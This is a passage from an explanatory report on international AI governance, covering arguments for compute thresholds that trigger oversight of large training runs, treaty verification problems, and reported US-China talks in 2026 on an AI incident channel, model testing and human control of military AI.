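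Defenders of compute limits reply that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, but a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take. Large training runs need expensive, specialised hardware, so a limit can leave hobbyists and most businesses alone. A limit can also trigger oversight instead of a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would use a compute threshold to decide which projects need strict oversight, including audits of the models and the developers' security. Defenders think a few years of such limits could be enough to improve safety research or prepare for dangerous uses.

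The defenders' case is stronger for a threshold that triggers oversight than for a permanent ban. If an oversight threshold is slightly outdated, inspectors miss some models they should have examined, but a slightly outdated ban may fail at its only purpose. Even oversight depends on inspectors being able to enter data centres, including military ones if it is to cover governments. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get governments to agree, but a government would also find it easiest to cheat at those sites.

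### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have begun to discuss its risks, but by late November 2026 they had apparently announced no limits on chips or training and no verification system. At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He believed the country was at least a year ahead of China and saw no reason to share its work.

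Even the incident channel needs further agreement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. The channel would give officials some practice in exchanging information about AI, but it would not let either country check the other's data centres.

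*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could help a later treaty, which would need both governments to accept the results.

Five days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American officials are already trying to control who can use chips, but they are doing so to restrict a rival's access, not as part of a limit that both countries accept.

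Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither country could easily verify the other's compliance from outside. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.
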